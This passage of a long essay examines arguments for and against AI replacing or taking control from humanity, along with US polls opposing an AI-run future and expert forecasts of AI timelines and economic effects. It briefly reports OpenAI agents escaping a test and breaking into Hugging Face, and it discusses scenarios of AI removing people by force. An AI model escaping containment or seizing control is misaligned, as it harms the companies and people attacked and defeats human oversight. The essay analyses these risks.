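He concluded that either AI or people with AI-enhanced minds would take over. The difference matters because enhanced people could keep their memories, families and legal rights. His fourth reason is also doubtful, since the cleverest people rarely run governments. As for the first, countries with no common government still agreed to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But superintelligence, unlike those chemicals, may have no affordable substitute.

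In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and said that people should embrace it with courage and pride. But even if AI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should embrace it, since death is inevitable too and doctors still try to postpone it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote. The story helps them because, if nobody can choose whether AI is developed, their companies don't have to defend developing it.

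Sutton has a separate reason for optimism. He thinks the world is in a bad state, so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said that change should be voluntary. But if humanity cannot agree on how to run the world, as he says in his first reason, some people will have succession forced on them.

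The charge of prejudice comes mainly from Hanson, who traces fear of AI to an instinctive fear of strange and powerful outsiders. He describes a fully "aligned" AI as one that people have permanently enslaved. Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* If AI systems have experiences, the comparison to slavery is a serious objection to how people might treat them. It is not a reason to create them, because deciding not to create them would not wrong them, just as a couple do not wrong a child by deciding not to have one.

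Hanson compares the fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth, imposed in case people in space come to outnumber those at home. He says the ban would be a mistake because no space people exist yet to be rivals. But people who don't exist yet also have no claim to be born, while people on Earth already have lives, plans and children to protect. They can object to losing these without despising whoever would replace them.

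### A comfortable life without influence

How bad replacement would be depends on how it happened. In the mildest case, AI runs the economy, the courts and the government well. Everyone has a good home, excellent medical care and plenty of free time, but no election, strike or protest can change anything important.

One worry is that the AI might stop being kind. If the chance of that were 5% in each century, it would be about 40% over a thousand years, and people would then have no way to defend themselves. To find out whether self-government has any value beyond protecting people, one has to assume that the AI will stay benevolent forever.

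John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), a despot who was both good and extraordinarily able. He objected that the despot's subjects would become passive, because people who cannot affect public decisions have little reason to think about them. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people ruled by a benevolent AI would be free only if they could remove it.

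Sutton replies that most people have little influence now and have far more control over their own lives and families than over the state. This is true of individuals, since one voter among 150 million almost never decides an election. But 150 million voters together can dismiss a government, and in this imagined world no number of people could. People would also lose a fair way to settle questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a city should preserve its old centre or build more homes there. The losing side can accept a decision made by its neighbours more easily than one made by a ruler nobody chose.

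People can govern themselves without making every decision. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, but they can change the banks' instructions or take the power back. People could similarly let AI do most of the work of governing and lose little that Mill or Pettit valued, provided they still argued about its aims and could dismiss it.

Losing work would matter even if everyone had an income. In the early 1930s, the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that jobs give people a daily timetable, contact with others, a shared purpose and a place in society, as well as pay. But the villagers were also very poor, so their experience is only a rough guide to a rich world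 without jobs, and many pensioners find other ways to fill their days.

Games might replace some of what people would lose. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people with no needs left would spend their time on games, which he defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People still play chess, even though engines play better. But a game cannot easily replace the knowledge that someone depends on you, which a nurse would lose if her patients did just as well without her. Teslo also raises this problem and finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

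### Researchers who expect to hand over control

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published an essay on 11 November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. A researcher at a leading AI company had told her that superintelligence would permanently disempower humanity. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no alternative and thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in the industry considered rule by a benevolent AI, which they call "handover", one of the better outcomes.

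Teslo traces one version to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She doubts anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one newcomer's impression, and it may blur the difference between expecting a handover and wanting one. The researcher she quotes expected a handover but didn't want one.

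The dispute became public on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives elsewhere were criticising a view common inside Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against a handover or a loss of human agency (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

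Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The nearest exception Mowshowitz could find was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes an Anthropic slide from the same year that described a "utopia ruled by God in a box".

Mowshowitz's more troubling criticism is that the heads of all the leading companies mostly know the public does not want a handover, but have no workable alternative if they build superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep people in charge. Even that would require limiting how fast AI improves, which Barak does not know how to do. A company could therefore sincerely oppose a handover and still cause one, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions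 to do.

### Dwindling by choice

People could also disappear without anyone harming them. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (The Guardian, 2026) describes a dinner party where a Silicon Valley host told guests who worked in AI that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the last. The population would fall from 8 billion to about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. Humans would die out after about 1,000 years, without anyone killing another person or breaking a law.

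Even people who lived full lives would lose something if humanity were replaced. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined that everyone became infertile but nobody died early. He argued that many activities would lose their point, because people count on others to continue them. A cancer researcher would have few future patients to help. AI successors could carry on some projects, such as mathematics, but a family recipe or a local festival would probably mean little to them.

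If people were free to choose whether to have children, though, the population would probably stop shrinking. The Amish have large families, and their numbers double about every twenty years. Communities like theirs would make up a growing share of the population until it began to grow again. If every community stopped having children, that would be a reason to suspect pressure, such as homes that no family could afford. As long as people kept enough land and power to change their minds, a smaller population would be much less worrying than a permanent handover.

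### Removal by force

Forced removal is the most clearly bad form of replacement. AI systems might kill people, sterilise them, or buy up the farmland and leave them to starve. The victims would lose their lives and their plans for the future. A more intelligent successor would not make up for that, just as a court would not let a happy family evict an unhappy one because it would enjoy the house more.

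Successionists who care only about the total amount of happiness have trouble explaining why it would be wrong to replace people with AI. On their view, replacing 8 billion people with 80 billion equally happy AI systems would make the world ten times better, and killing the people painlessly would count against it only slightly. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the view.

Even someone who accepts the case for creating new minds has little reason to want people gone. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AI systems that could spread to the stars, as Musk imagines, could leave the whole planet to people and give up very little. Moravec, Sutton and Hanson offer much more support for creating new minds than for removing existing ones.

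### What the public thinks

If succession has to be voluntary, as Sutton says, it matters what people want. The most direct evidence comes from a survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which Teslo (2026) describes in *Building an unpopular world*. It is unclear who paid for it. Respondents considered futures that AI companies present as successes:

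| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo concludes that Americans reject even a future in which AI goes well. That is a fair reading, though people may object because they cannot imagine having a secure income without work.

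The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against replacement, published its own poll, *New Poll* (2026), alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred a future in which AI serves people and does not replace them, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. But the popular option also included child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, so voters could choose it without having a view on replacement. The answers to a narrower question are more informative, with 77% wanting AI to stay under human control and 11% preferring to give it more independence for speed and scale.

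Pollsters with no campaign to promote have found similar worries. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten Americans want AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll, which the university funds itself, found in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival.

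Wording changes the size of these majorities. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A CBS News poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Blue Rose respondents had no such middle option, which may be why most of them pressed the button. In all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), negative views outnumbered positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

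These polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. They show that a company that handed control to AI today could not claim the American public's consent, let alone everyone else's. But the polls don't establish that a handover would be wrong, since majorities can be mistaken and opinions may change as people gain experience with AI.

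## How likely experts think replacement is, and why they disagree

Most Americans oppose handing control to AI, and experts disagree about how soon AI could take it on, if ever. In November 2026, some well-informed people thought superintelligence could arrive within a year. Others expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who distinguish capability from power, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that institutions will shape its effects as they shaped those of earlier inventions. The term doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

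Their argument begins with the steps between a discovery and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products, and reorganise their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. When factories first got electric motors, owners often put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. Productivity rose sharply only about forty years later, once they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines, and better motors would not have made that rebuilding happen sooner.

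Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but can do far more, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. In their view, a system gains power only when it gets access to money, machines or authority, and people can limit that access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They offer all this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

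People who expect rapid change reply that an AI agent is easier to adopt than a motor. It can use the same software and read the same instructions as a new employee, so a firm can start using it without rebuilding much, and the agent can help with the rebuilding. A sudden takeover would not require AI to spread through the economy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, most of the important events happen inside one AI company, which has strong reasons to reorganise quickly. AI already does part of the research at Anthropic, so the company has moved some way towards that scenario.

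*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, makes the different objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily resemble those of past technologies. That is right. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, wages rise for years and then collapse. The diffusion argument is good evidence about the speed of change but much weaker evidence about its eventual outcome.

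### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that they were predicting slow effects from AI, not a slowdown in AI research. They expected the effects to be slow even if AI kept improving fast, so they did not think a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They noted that American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone knows the harm caused by the delay in replacing it.

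They also argued that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and the leading models have changed greatly since.

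Their view of self-improving AI has shifted more. In 2025, they said that AI that improved its own design would still face outside obstacles, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gave this exception more prominence, saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

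By November, he and Kapoor were founding a research organisation partly to measure progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported that they had asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers had clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a program can check and on work that it can't. The rejections are useful evidence against imminent self-improvement, but their theory now depends more openly on whether this gap will last, and their opponents expect that it won't.

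The diffusion argument also covers only part of the danger. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it for jobs, because economic growth has been average and unemployment low, but not for safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose making society harder to damage, for example by paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. An AI system that sought power would not have to wait either, so people who worry about a sudden takeover can accept what Kapoor and Narayanan say about offices and factories.

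### How their predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction about forecasting has held up. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests in which professional forecasters led AI systems every time, though one lead was small enough to be chance. On a scale where zero is a tie, the professionals' lead grew from 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and they were still ahead of every individual AI system on a later leaderboard. Some papers claiming that AI has caught up test it on past events, so the answers can leak into the test. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues in *What Superforecasters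 Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that forecasters working with AI do best of all. If so, that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool.

Their prediction about persuasion looks doubtful now that AI has outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments aren't a clean test, since giving to charity costs money but may be exactly what the giver wants. The AI's lead over the debaters also depended on its speed, but AI would have that advantage in any real contest.

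They also thought AI could far outperform people on only a few mental tasks, as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like another. They judge people together with their tools, so they could answer that a mathematician using AI counts on the human side. But if people can always use the AI, it can never clearly surpass them, which makes the claim very hard to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against that, because OpenAI failed to contain its own agents despite having the skill and motive to do so. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that society can absorb such failures, since society absorbed this one.

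### Forecasts of rapid change

The heads of AI companies have forecast some of the earliest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

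His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. That is a far lower standard than discovering general relativity, so the two forecasts differ more than their dates make it seem. Both men work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near, although they know its unreleased models better than outsiders do.

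*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI research will become self-reinforcing within about three years and produce systems far beyond human experts, while Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20%. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone could sustain the process while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process, probably in 2027, and then quickly fix its own weaknesses. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long chain of improvements.

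Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is still as early as 2040. Both men think even a 20% chance would require a serious plan, and they say nobody has one.

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay anticipated part of the gradual disempowerment argument, has a similar view of the near term. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if companies do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His forecast does not cover whether the AI would try to overthrow the government.

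Kokotajlo's record deserves some weight. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) reviews an essay he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that he was right about the technology, but they say he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, and he has conceded this. Their theory would predict that pattern, though one forecaster's record can't settle the matter.

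### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some participants forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation that well. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

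The 69-year gap can't be a forecast of slow adoption if participants followed their instructions. In both questions, they were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so they should not have counted delays caused by laws or reluctant customers. An occupation also consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job.

Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap. The wording is a likely cause. Before the question about all occupations, participants considered several specific occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of the hardest jobs to automate, whereas "every task" may suggest a long list of ordinary tasks. Some participants may also have thought that a job includes things that no list of tasks would cover, such as taking responsibility, or may have considered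 adoption anyway.

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which is closer to FLI's fear of replacement. The median answer was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. The answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was. The forecasts were also unstable, as a survey one year earlier had put the 50% date for tasks at 2060.

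The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Participants estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

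The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the panel's forecast, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

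The panel has underestimated how fast AI capabilities would grow. In spring 2026, its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and 8-hour tasks by 2030. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By November, METR's time horizons for the best public models implied up to about 7 hours at 80% reliability, using the simple curve from earlier. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but in about six months AI seems to have made most of the progress the median expert expected by 2030.

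Experts and superforecasters who answered in summer 2025 and again later also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. Experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, and a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture. The most common answer is still that AI will be comparable to electricity.

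The Forecasting Research Institute earlier reported that its expert panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would describe progress that way. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 23% if they expected some colleagues to exaggerate. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

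### What economists expect

Economists expect much smaller effects even when they assume very capable AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists who study AI or teach in leading departments, along with AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all freelance programming and customer service, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

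If that happened, economists expected annual growth of about 3.5%, and they expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62%. Experts across the groups attributed about half of the decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but most adults would still be in the labour market twenty years after machines surpass them at most tasks. Participants knew that the scenario described what AI could do and that regulation or other obstacles could delay its use.

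Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. Better tests of AI would therefore settle only part of the dispute.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who signed FLI's letter, made one of the lowest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated the gain in productivity over ten years as

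gain = share of tasks AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4%, the gain is 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. According to Karger and colleagues, economists who used a similar method with different assumptions estimated gains of up to 1.3 points a year.

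Acemoglu's figures are based on what GPT-4 could do, and they now look too low. If AI could affect half of all tasks, was profitable to use for half of those and saved 30% on them, the gain would be 7.5%, more than ten times his estimate. Even that is far from explosive growth, because the formula counts each saving once and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

Models of explosive growth include that effect. In the simple economy described earlier, where output is the square root of capital times labour, quadrupling capital while the number of workers stays fixed only doubles output. If owners can also buy AI workers, quadrupling both quadruples output, and the owners can reinvest the gain in still more AI workers. If AI also does the research, growth itself speeds up. If the first doubling of the economy took 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, infinitely many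 doublings would fit into 40 years. A shortage of energy, land or something else would therefore have to stop the process.

Acemoglu and these models make different assumptions about whether AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research. If it can't, the tasks that still need people limit how fast the economy can grow. In a 2024 review, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour. The economists in Karger's survey doubted that growth would explode even then, because they expected slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. They may be right about the first years, but firms are unlikely to go two decades without adopting AI that is cheaper and better than human workers.

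### Official concern

Governments now express worries that sounded extreme when FLI published its letter. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

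The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human limits and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

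Neither statement gives a probability, and politicians mostly rely on the same experts who disagree with one another. The statements are more useful as evidence about whether people will resist. Jedlička objected that people in stories of gradual disempowerment hardly react, and two rival governments have now at least begun to react, though neither has yet made its AI companies slow down.

### Where the two sides differ

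| Point in dispute | Slow change | Rapid change | Seen by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly ability becomes use | Decades, because organisations change slowly | Years, because agents can fit into existing jobs | No mass unemployment, but fewer young workers in exposed US occupations |
| Whether AI research can feed on itself | Chips, data and outside obstacles limit it | Probably, from about 2027 | AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, but reviewers rejected agents' own papers |
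| Whether AI beats trained people at persuasion and forecasting | No, or not by much | Yes | AI won at persuasion, while professionals stayed ahead at forecasting |
| Whether people can keep control | Yes, with ordinary safeguards | Probably not, unless companies slow down | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company, but people stopped them |
| Size of the economic effect | From under 0.1 to about 1 point of extra growth a year | Explosive growth once AI can do nearly all work | US growth close to average |
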